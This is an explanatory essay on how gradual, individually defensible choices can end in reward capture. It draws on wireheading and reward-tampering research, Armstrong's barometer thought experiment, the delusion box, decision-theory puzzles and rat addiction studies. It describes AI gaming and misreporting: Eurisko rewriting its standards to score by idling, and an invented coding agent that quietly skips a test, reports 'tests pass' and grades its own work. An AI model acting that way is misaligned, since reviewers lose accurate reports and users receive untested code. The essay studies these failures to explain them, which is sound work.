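# How small, reasonable comfort choices can lead to reward capture

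## What is reward capture, and what would make it gradual?

Reward capture is the state in which an agent's behaviour serves its reward signal but no longer serves what the signal is meant to track. An agent is anything that chooses actions and adjusts to their results, such as a rat, a person, a recommender system or a language model that writes code. The reward signal is the number or feeling that the agent uses to judge how well it is doing, and that guides its learning or choices. For example, a call-centre worker whose pay depends on the number of calls handled might start hanging up on customers to fit more calls in, which raises the count without helping the customers.

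That worker might adopt the trick deliberately, in one afternoon. Or the calls might get a few seconds shorter each week, each time for a decent reason (a queue is building, this customer has phoned before), until nobody gets any help. The slow route is a slide, a sequence of choices that are each defensible at the time but end in reward capture. "Reward capture" and "slide" are working terms. Researchers study the pattern under other names, including wireheading, reward hacking, reward tampering and, in people, addiction.

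### Signals, policies and drift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. The *Definitions* in the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's textbook on training language models with human feedback, cover the standard terms. Reward is a single number that measures how desirable an action or state is. The policy is the agent's rule for picking actions, written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is the text it produces. Training adjusts the policy in many small steps, and engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. They can then look across the checkpoints for a behaviour's onset, the first training step at which it appears in more than a set share of attempts, such as half.

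Comparing two checkpoints takes a measure of how far one policy's choices differ from another's. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the two policies give to a choice x. The divergence measures how much more probable each choice is under P than under Q, on a log scale, averaged over the choices P makes. It is zero when the two policies behave identically. In an invented example, a coding agent skips a certain test 10% of the time at the start of training and 50% of the time at the end. The divergence of the end from the start is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9), about 0.51. Swapping the two policies gives 0.37, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, as Lambert also warns in *Lecture 10* of the book's companion course.

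In the same example, the measured change depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the checkpoint the agent is compared with. Suppose skipping rises from 10% to 50% in four equal steps. Measured against the checkpoint just before it (a moving baseline), no step has a divergence above 0.05, and the divergences shrink as skipping becomes more common. They add up to about 0.12, less than a quarter of the divergence from the starting checkpoint (a fixed baseline). Trainers often build a fixed baseline into the reward by subtracting a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from a saved reference model. Lambert reports that recent recipes for tool-using agents, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave that penalty out.

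KL divergence measures any change, good or bad. To judge whether a change is for the worse, we need to look at the gap between a measure and its purpose. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task its designers have in mind. In the paper's running example, an agent on a grid earns a point for each diamond it pushes into a goal area and loses one for each rock. If the agent could edit the scoring program to count rocks as diamonds, its observed reward would rise as the goal area filled with rocks.

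Almost every measure has some such gap, and a gap alone is not capture. The trouble starts when behaviour follows the measure instead of what it is meant to track. Everitt and Hutter (2018) connect this to Goodhart's law in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, using Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They consider an agent that short-circuits its own reward signal a rather extreme instance of the law.

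### From the rat's lever to the reward counter

The best-known case of reward capture comes from experiments on rats. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* traces it to a rat that kept returning to the spot in an open field where it had received a pulse of current to the brain. James Olds noticed this, and he and Peter Milner gave rats a lever that switched the current on. They reported the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, they let each rat press the lever for three hours with the current connected, then for half an hour with it off, and compared the share of time it spent pressing. Olds and Milner called the reward's control over behaviour "extreme".

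*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) shows how quickly reward capture developed in rats that could press a pedal to stimulate their own brains. When the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times an hour or less after that. With the electrode in a good spot, a rat searched the box after its first stimulation, found the pedal again, and by the second or third press had settled into one or two presses a second. Learning took a minute or two. Some electrode placements produced 7,000 presses an hour. Rats that had an hour a day at the pedal kept the same rate for as many months as Olds ran them. They also crossed an electrified grid to reach it, bearing stronger shocks than hungry rats would bear for food.

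The rats' behaviour depended on the electrode's position. One rat with an electrode in the septal area, towards the front of the brain, pressed the pedal 1,000 times in its daily hour but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for a full day, which suggests it had had enough. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no sign of this. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. In some animals the capture was close to total, but it began suddenly and then held steady instead of building gradually.

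The word "wirehead" came later, from fiction. Larry Niven's 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* features people who run current into their own pleasure centres. Writers on AI took the term over for machines that get at their own reward. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, stretches it to drugs, counterfeit money and exam cheating, all of which yield the reward without the productive work. (He also tells the rat story more grimly than Olds does, with sleep among the things the animals gave up.)

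His two machine examples come from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s that could revise its own rules. Left running overnight, it once changed its standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, then met the new standard by doing nothing until morning. Another time, a rule arose that searched for highly rated rules and listed itself as one of their proposers, which earned it a very high rating.

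### Hacking, tampering and a sky full of barometers

Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how the score measures the work. Wireheading, or reward tampering, is interfering with the reward signal or the information it is based on. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking but distinguishes the two because a badly specified reward needs a better specification, while wireheading needs a design in which the agent cannot interfere with its own reward signal. The paper's experiment, in which models set their own grades, concerns wireheading. Everitt and colleagues draw the boundary differently. Their "reward tampering" covers changes to the program that computes the reward and to the information that program receives, but excludes merely gaming a reward function.

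Some cases could count as either ordinary reward hacking or wireheading. Africa and Ting's examples of ordinary reward hacking include a robotic gripper that learned to hover between a camera and an object, so that it seemed to be holding the object. But the camera is part of the measuring apparatus, so this could equally count as wireheading.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), went looking for the border with a thought experiment. An AI controls the weather, and its reward depends on raising air pressure. It might:

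- rewrite its internal reward counter, or alter the wire that feeds the counter;
- threaten the people who decide what goes down the wire;
- take over the world's barometers and set them all to read high;
- build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air;
- fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide.

Armstrong counts every case up to and including the domes as clear wireheading, but not the carbon dioxide plan. That plan would be a disaster for the people who wanted nicer weather, but it would actually raise the pressure. By his definition, an agent wireheads when, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that people use to measure the goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. Size is what separates the cases, since a barometer is tiny compared with the atmosphere, while the carbon dioxide plan works on the same scale as the goal.

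Armstrong then imagines the domes growing and merging until a single dome covers the planet, which no longer counts as wireheading. There is no particular point in that growth at which it stops being wireheading. He finds the same vagueness in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a learning program circled forever, hitting the same targets for points. He thinks this is probably not wireheading, because hitting targets is much of the game. The same behavior in a city-building game would come closer to wireheading, because the score there stands for a much wider range of activity.

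This supports the gradual story, since an agent could cross such a border without any single step taking it across. But a commenter on Armstrong's post raised an objection that deserves more attention than it got, which is that no reasonably simple goal makes medium-sized domes the best plan. An agent that works out its best plan will build either small domes or one enormous one, and will jump from one to the other if its goal shifts a little. Even if the possible behaviours form a smooth range, the agent has no reason to move through them gradually. Gradual capture therefore requires an agent that changes its behaviour in small steps, through learning, through habit or by judging one choice at a time.

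### The delusion box

Theorists have mostly studied the other sort of agent. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an ideal planner with access to a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses and can replace any observation with another. The box initially passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it. Since the reward is part of what the agent observes, an agent built to maximise reward can set the box to deliver the maximum reward, 1, forever.

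When would it do so? Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if one generously assumes perfect rewards in a world with no box. The agent therefore switches no later than the moment when

$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work switches to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of it, while one that earns 0.9 may hold out until it is about 91% sure. The belief can build up slowly, but the behaviour changes at a threshold because the agent chooses by comparing the two options. Ring and Orseau conclude that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs would use the box too. Only an agent that seeks knowledge mostly leaves it alone, because it can learn little from a box that hides the world. They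 compare the reward-maximiser to a drug user, except that it keeps its ability to reason.

Africa and Ting prove a related result. If a tampering action always brings the maximum reward of 1, and honest work never averages more than some r below 1, then tampering beats working by at least 1 − r, however heavily the agent weights future reward. This shows that tampering is the best action by the agent's own signal, but it doesn't explain how a learner that started out doing the task would come to tamper.

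It is also unclear how many real agents reason this way. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that an agent which learns from reward and plans ahead generally has goals, but that maximising the reward signal is generally not what it is trying to do. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an idealised agent has an incentive to take control of its reward, because no observation can refute the hypothesis that the reward itself was the goal. The two arguments concern different agents and could both be right. If the first holds for a given system, any reward capture would have to happen without the system aiming at it.

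### Comfort choices and slides

A comfort choice is a choice that makes the agent's situation easier or its signal better now, at some small cost to the task. The word implies nothing about feelings; a program that skips a slow step makes a comfort choice in this sense. A slide is a sequence of comfort choices that ends in reward capture and meets three tests:

1. Each step had a defence at the time. A fair reviewer who saw only that step, with the information then available, would have let it pass.
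2. The harm lies in the sum. No single step does much damage, but the steps together do.
3. No step was a decision to be captured. At no point did the agent weigh the task against the signal and pick the signal.

The reviewer is needed because a rat or a simple learning program has no reasons to give. The test about decisions is the hardest to apply because it concerns what happened inside the agent. It also distinguishes slides from reward-seeking, in which an agent's beliefs about what the grader rewards determine what it does.

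The famous cases don't meet these tests well. The delusion box involves a single decision. Eurisko sat idle at night because of a change in its standards that no reviewer would have approved. The rats are harder to rule out, because a rat loses almost nothing by pressing once and no rat decided to give anything up. But gradual capture has to end in a different state from its early steps, and the rats were already captured by the third press. The thousands of presses that followed only repeated the same act. The closest the older literature comes to describing gradual capture is a passing remark by Yampolskiy. He considers a safeguard that lets an agent edit its reward function but undoes each edit after a short while, and objects that a series of temporary edits could leave the agent in the same bad state as a permanent one.

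In an invented example of how a full slide into reward capture might look, a coding agent maintains a payments library, and its reward signal is each change's review score. The full test suite takes forty minutes, including thirty for one currency conversion test.

In the first week, the agent corrects a comment in the code and skips the slow test. Most engineers would do the same, since a comment cannot break currency conversion. The agent then starts skipping the test for small code changes too, which is still usually right because the test would catch a fault in, say, one small change out of fifty. After each session it writes a summary with the line "tests pass", which is true of the tests it ran. Before long it starts each new session by reading that summary instead of rerunning the tests, which is also sensible because nobody has touched the code in between. Then the human reviewer,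 short of time and pleased with the agent's record, asks it to fill in the review score from a checklist. One item is whether all tests pass, and the agent ticks it based on its summary.

By now the scores are perfect and the slow currency test has not run for a hundred changes. Each skip carried a 2% risk of letting a fault through, so the chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Each step also removed a safeguard that would have limited the harm from another. Trusting the summary would have done no harm if the test had run, and self-grading would have done little harm if the summary had been complete. The early skips were corner-cutting, but by the end the agent writes the evidence that sets its own score, which is very close to Armstrong's narrow channel. The reviewer took one of the steps by handing the grading over to the agent, and that was a comfort choice too.

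If the agent had instead worked out in the second month that nobody checks the currency test, and had stopped running it because the score would not suffer, that would be deliberate reward hacking. It would fail the third test, even though the record of skipped tests could look the same in both cases.

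## How can every step be reasonable when the whole sequence is not?

In a slide, each step passes a fair review, but nobody would accept the total. It isn't obvious that both can be true, because a bad total suggests that at least one step was bad and that a careful reviewer would have caught it. Philosophers call the wider difficulty a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines this as a series of choices that serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them.

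Reasonable steps can add up to an unreasonable sequence in at least four ways. The harm from a step may be too small to notice, may fall on later choices, or may be far enough in the future to look small. The person judging the steps may also change along the way. Some economists argue, however, that a person could foresee the whole path and still be right to take it.

### Steps too small to feel

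In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the increments are so small that he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try all the settings. Then he must return the dial to where it was and either leave it there or move it up by one for $10,000. He can never move down. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million, and he would gladly give it all back to be at 0 again.

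His preferences go in a circle. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1000, but he prefers 0 to 1000. Economists call such preferences intransitive and usually count them as irrational, partly because other people can exploit them. For example, someone who prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a dollar for each trade up. After three trades he has the computer he started with and three dollars less. But Quinn's man seems sane. Most people would share each of his preferences, and Quinn thought most people were in a similar position. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's everyday cases, which run from one more bite of food to "pleasurable moments of idleness and wasted lives".

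Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, reply that the man has overlooked some of the evidence. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, set out the argument before criticising it. Suppose the man visits each setting many times and describes the feeling each time in words such as "slightly painful". He describes the first and last settings differently, so how often he uses each description must change between some neighbouring settings. He might say "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next. He can't feel that difference on any single occasion, but his record is evidence that the expected pain has gone up, and a man who cares about pain should take that increase into account.

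Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, go further and find a contradiction in the set-up. If setting 0 doesn't hurt, and every setting feels exactly like the one before, then setting 1000 doesn't hurt either. But setting 1000 does hurt, so at least one step must change what the man feels, however fine the steps are. This is true even if his senses are coarse, just as a meter that shows only whole kilovolts still changes from 0 to 1 at some point as the voltage rises. Two neighbouring settings can still seem identical when he switches back and forth between them, because what he feels may depend on what he felt just before, or because his memory of the first may blur into the second.

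A weaker version of the puzzle survives. Suppose some steps do hurt a little more, but so little that $10,000 easily seems worth it. Voorhoeve and Binmore trace this reasoning to a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied: when two options are close on one dimension, people ignore that dimension and decide on the other. Say three job applicants have these scores, and the employer ignores any gap of one point:

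| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

A has more experience than B, and B has more than C. But C scores two points higher than A on intelligence, which is too much to ignore, so an employer who cares most about intelligence will pick C over A. Tversky got experimental subjects to make circular choices like these, and when he told them, they typically thought they had made a mistake. The self-torturer likewise ignores the added pain a thousand times in a row, although pain determines the choice between the first setting and the last.

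If pain can be valued in money, some of the steps must be bad bargains, even if the man can't identify them. He would give up $10 million to undo all thousand steps, so the average step harms him by more than the $10,000 he receives for it. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that he value each setting relative to setting 0 instead of the setting next to it. In their example, moving from 0 to 11 is worth $60,000 to a woman called Alice, but she would pay $50,000 to avoid moving from 0 to 749, so setting 11 is better for her than 749. Using this fixed baseline gives every setting a single value, which prevents her preferences from going in a circle.

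Tenenbaum and Raffman don't accept that some of the steps are bad bargains in themselves. They describe Barry, who has chronic back pain and gets a one-off offer of $100,000 for an injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. Surely he may take it, whatever his present level of pain. But if the self-torturer should refuse a certain step because it is a bad bargain, then Barry should refuse the same bargain at the same level of pain. So they think the reason to refuse must come from the series. They also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who has forgotten the earlier steps, expects no later ones and blames his pain on an injury. He ends up in the same agony but doesn't seem irrational.

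Their second objection concerns smoking. Suppose every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Each cigarette then involves the same trade-off, so standard theory allows a smoker with stable preferences only two rational policies, always smoking or never smoking. It would be irrational to plan to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit, which they find hard to believe. This objection seems weaker than they suggest, because if the pleasure of a cigarette outweighs the risk today, it's not clear why it wouldn't tomorrow.

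Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. A writer can skip any particular hour of work and still finish the book, but not if he skips every hour. A person can therefore fail at the project without making any single irrational choice, which Tenenbaum and Raffman call "top-down irrationality". Living a life fairly free of pain is also a vague project. It requires the self-torturer to stop somewhere but lets him choose among many settings.

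White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this permission is too loose. If a nearby nuclear plant is leaking radiation, it would be absurd to justify staying at your desk on the grounds that each hour of writing belongs to a vague project. He proposes that the self-torturer may take a step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start, even if he never made one. To find such a plan, the self-torturer can compare settings far enough apart to tell which he prefers, such as 0, 50, 100 and so on. If 300 beats every lower setting on that list and 350 doesn't, no reasonable plan goes far past 300. White thinks the man goes wrong by judging each setting only against the "shifting baseline" of the one before.

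The dispute is still open. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that the vague-projects argument fails for most such projects and for the self-torturer himself. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore argues that taking the next step can always best satisfy the man's preferences without always being what he ought to do. A reviewer who sees only one step of a slide at a time is in the same position as the man with amnesia. If Voorhoeve and Binmore are right, that reviewer will miss the bad steps, though on Tenenbaum and Raffman's view there may be none.

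### Costs that land on later choices

Any pain from the self-torturer's steps comes immediately, but a choice often does its harm later, by making other choices less rewarding. Herrnstein and Prelec's *Melioration* (1991) discusses rates such as how often a person exercises, how hard a freelancer works and how much someone spends on lottery tickets. People rarely choose these rates directly. They choose whether to exercise today, and those daily choices add up to the rate. In an example from LibreTexts' *Behavioral Economics*, someone repeatedly chooses between television and a video game, and the pleasure of each depends on how often they have chosen it before.

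Melioration is the tendency to choose whichever option has the higher rate of reward at the moment, ignoring how the choice affects later rewards. Herrnstein and Prelec argue that it leads people to make predictably worse choices than they could, judged by their own preferences.

A small example shows how. Someone chooses again and again between work and comfort, and x is the share of comfort among the last ten choices. Work pays 6 − 5x and comfort pays 8 − 5x. If the share stays at x, the average payoff is

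$$(1-x)(6-5x) + x(8-5x) = 6 - 3x$$

| Comfort choices in the last ten | Work pays | Comfort pays | Average payoff at that share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Comfort yields 2 more than work in every row, but the average falls from 6 to 3 as comfort replaces work. Each comfort choice gains 2 immediately, then stays in the record for the next ten choices and takes 0.5 off each of them, whether they are comfort or work, for a total loss of 5.

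The decline is easy to miss at first because it starts with an improvement. A steady worker who switches permanently to comfort earns 8, 7.5, 7 and 6.5 on her first four choices, all more than the 6 she earned per choice before. Her running total is higher than work would have given her through the eighth choice, equal after the ninth and lower after the tenth. From the eleventh choice on, she earns 3 each time.

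Going back is unpleasant in the same way. Her first work choice gives her a reward of 1, when another comfort choice would have given her 3, and she needs nine work choices to recover what she lost. If she tests her habits by trying a little work, she will correctly find that it is less rewarding. Unlike the self-torturer's steps, these differences are large enough to notice, but it is hard to connect today's low reward with choices she made some time ago.

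Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, tested people in situations like this. In six procedures, volunteers chose between two alternatives to earn money. Both alternatives always paid, so there was no gambling, but the speed or size of the payment depended on the person's recent choices. Volunteers commonly leaned towards the alternative that paid better at the moment, which reduced their total earnings.

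This could be short-sightedness or ignorance. Someone who doesn't know that payments depend on her own past choices has good reason to prefer the option that has been paying more. *Melioration as Rational Choice* (Sims, Neth and colleagues, 2013) defends melioration along these lines, as a sensible way to choose in an uncertain environment. The woman in the example would be making a mistake if she knew the two formulas and wanted the highest total. If she had seen only the payoffs, whether she was making a mistake would depend on whether she'd had enough evidence to work out the pattern.

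### The pull of the near reward

She could also know the formulas and still choose comfort, because she cares less about losses that come later. *Specious Reward* (Ainslie, 1975) quotes the economist W. S. Jevons, who held that to get the most out of life, people should let future pleasures and pains affect them as strongly as present ones, with some allowance for uncertainty. People and other animals instead discount the future, and the shape of the discounting matters as much as the amount.

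Economists usually assume that a reward loses a constant percentage of its value for each day of delay. Ainslie argues that the value is closer to the reward divided by the delay, which gives a more sharply bowed curve called a hyperbola. A common way to write it is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k sets how steep the discounting is.

Let k be 1 per day, and compare a reward of 50 with a reward of 100 that comes three days later. Ten days before the smaller reward, the two are worth about 4.5 and 7.1, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. Once the smaller reward is available, they are worth 50 and 25, and he takes the smaller one. His preference flips two days before the smaller reward arrives. Someone who discounts by a constant 20% a day would value the larger reward slightly more at any distance, because both values shrink at the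 same rate.

A single lapse of this kind does little harm, but the situation repeats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who wants to save for a decent retirement. Each time she could save, she prefers to buy one more small treat and start saving next time. She may never start, even though she sincerely intends to every time.

The same thing happens in the example of work and comfort. Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically, with k equal to 1 per choice. Ten choices ahead, he values the gain from one comfort choice at 0.18 and its later losses at 0.31, so he plans to work. When the moment comes, he has learned nothing new, but he now values the gain at 2 and the losses at about 1, so he picks comfort.

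This mechanism fits the idea of a slide less well than the others do, because each step is defensible only if we judge it at the right moment. A reviewer who looked at one treat on the day would probably let it pass, but the woman herself had decided against it a month earlier and will regret it a month later.

### A judge who changes

So far, the person choosing has had the same values throughout. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a case in which each choice changes them. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. *Slippery Slopes and the Alien Explanation* (2024) explains that he accepts because a Gandhi with 99% of his original reluctance is still very much a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity. Then he gets the same offer again. The original Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop, but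 the man who decides about the sixth pill has only 95% of Gandhi's reluctance, so he might take it.

Suppose that at each stage Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to five percentage points less reluctant to murder than he currently is, but no more. At first he would accept a drop to 95% but refuse a drop to 90%, yet once he is at 95%, he accepts 90%. After twenty rounds he has $100 million for charity and no objection to murder, and he approved of each round of pills by the values he held at the time.

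Gandhi goes wrong because he compares each change with the person he has already become, not with the person he was at the start. This can happen even though he knows exactly what each pill does, and even if he doesn't discount the future at all, so none of the earlier explanations is needed here.

One objection is that Gandhi should have foreseen this. If the original Gandhi knows that the 95% Gandhi will take more pills, he can't count on stopping at 95%. Unless he can bind his later selves, he must choose between no pills and all of them. He should then refuse the first million, odd as that looks when the first pill would barely change him. He ends up taking them all only if he misjudges his future self or doesn't think about him.

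It is also harder to say who has been harmed in Gandhi's case because, unlike the self-torturer at setting 1000, the final Gandhi doesn't want to return the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concentrates on people whose lasting concerns suffer from their own choices. It sets aside people who have changed so much that they have no lasting concerns, since inconsistency may be unavoidable for them. We can call Gandhi's path a mistake only if we judge it by the values he started with, and someone who no longer holds those values can reasonably ask why we should use them.

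Only Gandhi's slide needs the agent's values to change. The self-torturer wants the same things at the end as at the beginning. In the example of work and comfort, the payoffs change while the woman follows one rule throughout. The hyperbolic discounter changes his mind about particular rewards as they get closer, but his discount curve stays the same. Real cases can combine these mechanisms, for instance when a drug alters the body of a person who began taking it with ordinary tastes.

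### Could the slide be the plan?

Everything so far assumes that ending up badly off means something went wrong. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, deny this even for addiction. *Becker, Grossman, and Murphy (1991) on Rational Addiction* (2015) gives the heart of their model, which is that a person's satisfaction at time t is

$$U(t) = u[c(t), S(t), y(t)]$$

Here c is how much of the addictive good the person consumes, y is everything else, and S is a stock of "addictive capital" that past consumption builds up. The stock can make a person worse off while making the next dose more attractive. The person in the model knows all this and picks the whole path of consumption that gives her the most satisfaction over her life, with later years discounted, rather than choosing one cigarette at a time.

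Becker and Murphy show that such a person can develop a heavy habit from a very small start. When past consumption strongly raises the appeal of present consumption, some levels of consumption are unstable, so a small move away from them tends to grow. In a made-up example, ten cigarettes a day is such a level, and a smoker's distance from it grows by a fifth each month. Someone who smokes eleven a day will be at about nineteen after a year, while someone who smokes nine will be down to about one. A stressful month could decide which way a person goes. The climb is gradual, and nobody in the model has made an error.

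In the example of work and comfort, whether each choice is reasonable depends on how heavily a person discounts the future and how many choices she has left. A comfort choice gains 2 now and loses 0.5 on each of the next ten choices. Suppose she discounts at a constant rate, so her preferences don't reverse over time. If each further choice counts for 10% less than the one before, the losses are worth 2.93 to her today and comfort is a mistake. If each counts for 20% less, they are worth 1.79, and she is right to choose comfort every time. The break-even rate is about 18%. Comfort is also right for a perfectly patient person with only four choices left, because most of the losses would fall after her last choice. An observer who saw only the choices and payoffs couldn't tell either of these people from someone who had misunderstood the payoffs.

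The model makes the testable prediction that people who plan ahead will respond to future prices. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* reports that earlier evidence for this was very fragile, and tests it better with cigarette taxes that US states had passed but that were not yet in effect. Smokers cut down once they knew that a tax rise was coming. This is good evidence that smokers look ahead, but not that they weigh the future as their own long-term plans would require, because the woman who keeps postponing her savings could look ahead too. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than others.

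Many addicts want to stop and look for ways to restrain themselves, which is strange if they are carrying out their best plan. A defender of the theory could answer that they regret their circumstances and not their choices, like someone who took a bad job because the alternatives were worse. That may be true of some addicts, but the answer also makes the theory hard to refute, because a steep enough discount rate can make almost any decline look optimal. Calling a slide rational therefore explains very little unless someone measures the discount rate separately.

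White's work on the self-torturer offers a more useful test of when a slide is a mistake. It applies if the person could have planned for the whole series at the start and knew, or should have known, that some of the plans were bad. She then makes a mistake when she takes a step that belongs only to the bad plans while a reasonable plan is still open to her, unless something relevant has changed in a way she couldn't have foreseen.

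By this test, the man with amnesia makes no mistake, and neither do volunteers who can't yet know how their choices affect their payments. The steadily impatient person who prefers comfort also makes no mistake, because she would have planned the same path from the start. The self-torturer who goes to 1000 does make a mistake, and so does the woman who never starts saving.

Gandhi is the hard case, because at 95% he could make a new plan that he finds perfectly reasonable. White's rule is that when plans for different periods conflict, the plan that covers the longest period takes priority. Under that rule, Gandhi would have to follow the plan he could have made before the first pill, so the sixth pill would be a mistake even though he no longer sees it as one.

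## What does addiction research show about escalation?

The self-torturer and the pill-taking Gandhi are thought experiments, but researchers can measure escalation in addiction by counting every dose an animal takes from the first day. Olds's rats were pressing the pedal at full speed within minutes of finding it. Rats that press for drugs can keep increasing their intake for weeks, so they are a better test of whether capture can be gradual.

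### Six hours a day

Serge Ahmed and George Koob published the standard experiment in 1998. *Neurobiological mechanisms in the transition from drug use to drug dependence* (Koob, Ahmed and colleagues, 2003) describes it and the work that followed. Rats first learned to press a lever that infused cocaine into a vein. For the next 22 sessions, twelve rats had the lever for one hour a day (short access) and twelve had it for six hours (long access).

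The short-access rats took a small, steady amount throughout, while the long-access rats' intake rose, and from the fifth session their daily total was reliably higher than in the first. In most sessions from the fifth on, the long-access rats also took more infusions in their first hour than the short-access rats took in their only hour, so they weren't just using the extra time.

Ahmed and Koob then varied the dose. Rats press more often when each infusion contains less cocaine, as if they were keeping the drug near a preferred level, or set point. The long-access rats took more than the short-access rats at every dose, so Ahmed and Koob inferred that their set point had risen. In a follow-up, *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation*, they cut the pause after each infusion to four seconds, so that it would hardly limit how fast the rats could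 take the drug. The long-access rats still took almost twice as much as the short-access rats at every dose.

The basic result is well supported. *The Science of Making Drug-Addicted Animals* (Ahmed, 2012) reviews 49 studies of access time and reports that the effect extends to heroin and methamphetamine, though not to nicotine. Ahmed estimates that about 70% of long-access rats escalate, compared with 12% of short-access rats, whose intake can stay level for months. Repeated use alone is therefore not enough for most rats, which escalate only if they can take a lot of the drug each day.

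### Allostasis

Koob and Michel Le Moal explain escalation through allostasis. In homeostasis, the body corrects any departure from a fixed set point, as when sweating brings its temperature back down. In allostasis the set point itself moves. Koob (1997), writing with Le Moal, described addiction as "a continuous process of hedonic homeostatic dysregulation", where "hedonic" means to do with pleasure. The process runs roughly as follows:

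1. The drug raises activity in the brain's reward circuits.
2. The brain counteracts the rise. After rats have taken cocaine for twelve hours, dopamine and serotonin are low in a reward area called the nucleus accumbens, and during withdrawal a stress chemical surges in the amygdala.
3. This reaction outlasts the drug, so the animal ends up worse off than before the dose.
4. If the next dose comes before the animal has recovered, it starts from a lower baseline.
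5. A larger dose makes up the difference, but it also causes a larger reaction.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this can go. Suppose one dose lifts a person's mood by 10 points and later leaves a deficit of 2, and a fifth of any deficit wears off by the next day. He takes the drug daily, adjusting the dose to reach the original high. On the second day he needs 1.16 doses, and every later daily increase is smaller. After 17 days he needs three doses, and eventually his dose levels off at five. By then his high is the same as on the first day, but his mood before each dose is 40 points lower. If he took the drug every second day instead, his dose would level off at about one and a half.

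Koob and colleagues tested the idea with electrodes like the ones Olds had used. They measured each rat's reward threshold, the weakest current it would work for. A rising threshold means the stimulation has become less rewarding. In long-access rats, the threshold did not return to normal before the next session, so each day's rise added to the last. Thresholds did not climb from session to session in short-access rats or in rats that had no cocaine. Over the same period, the long-access rats increased their cocaine intake from about 75 infusions a day to 125.

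After escalation, a test dose of cocaine improved the rats' response to stimulation by as much as before, though from a lower baseline. This is evidence against the simpler explanation of tolerance, meaning that the drug had lost some of its effect.

Another of their experiments suggests that an hour a day does so little harm because small amounts leave no measurable rise in thresholds that could accumulate. Rats that took 10 or 20 infusions had lower thresholds fifteen minutes later and normal ones after two hours. After 40 infusions, thresholds fell at first but were above normal two hours later and again the next day. After 80, they were still raised two days later.

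The rate at which thresholds rose correlated strongly with the growth in intake (0.78), but a 2014 experiment, summarised in Oxford University Press' *Animal models of compulsive cocaine use*, provides better evidence of a cause. Bursts of dopamine release shrank as rats escalated their intake, and L-DOPA, which the body converts into dopamine, reversed the escalation.

Allostasis also shifts the reason for taking the drug from pleasure to relief. Each later dose, considered on its own, is then easier to defend, because a person in withdrawal will feel better after taking it. Ahmed notes that, on one view, people who use a drug to avoid physical withdrawal are rational and voluntary users, not compulsive ones.

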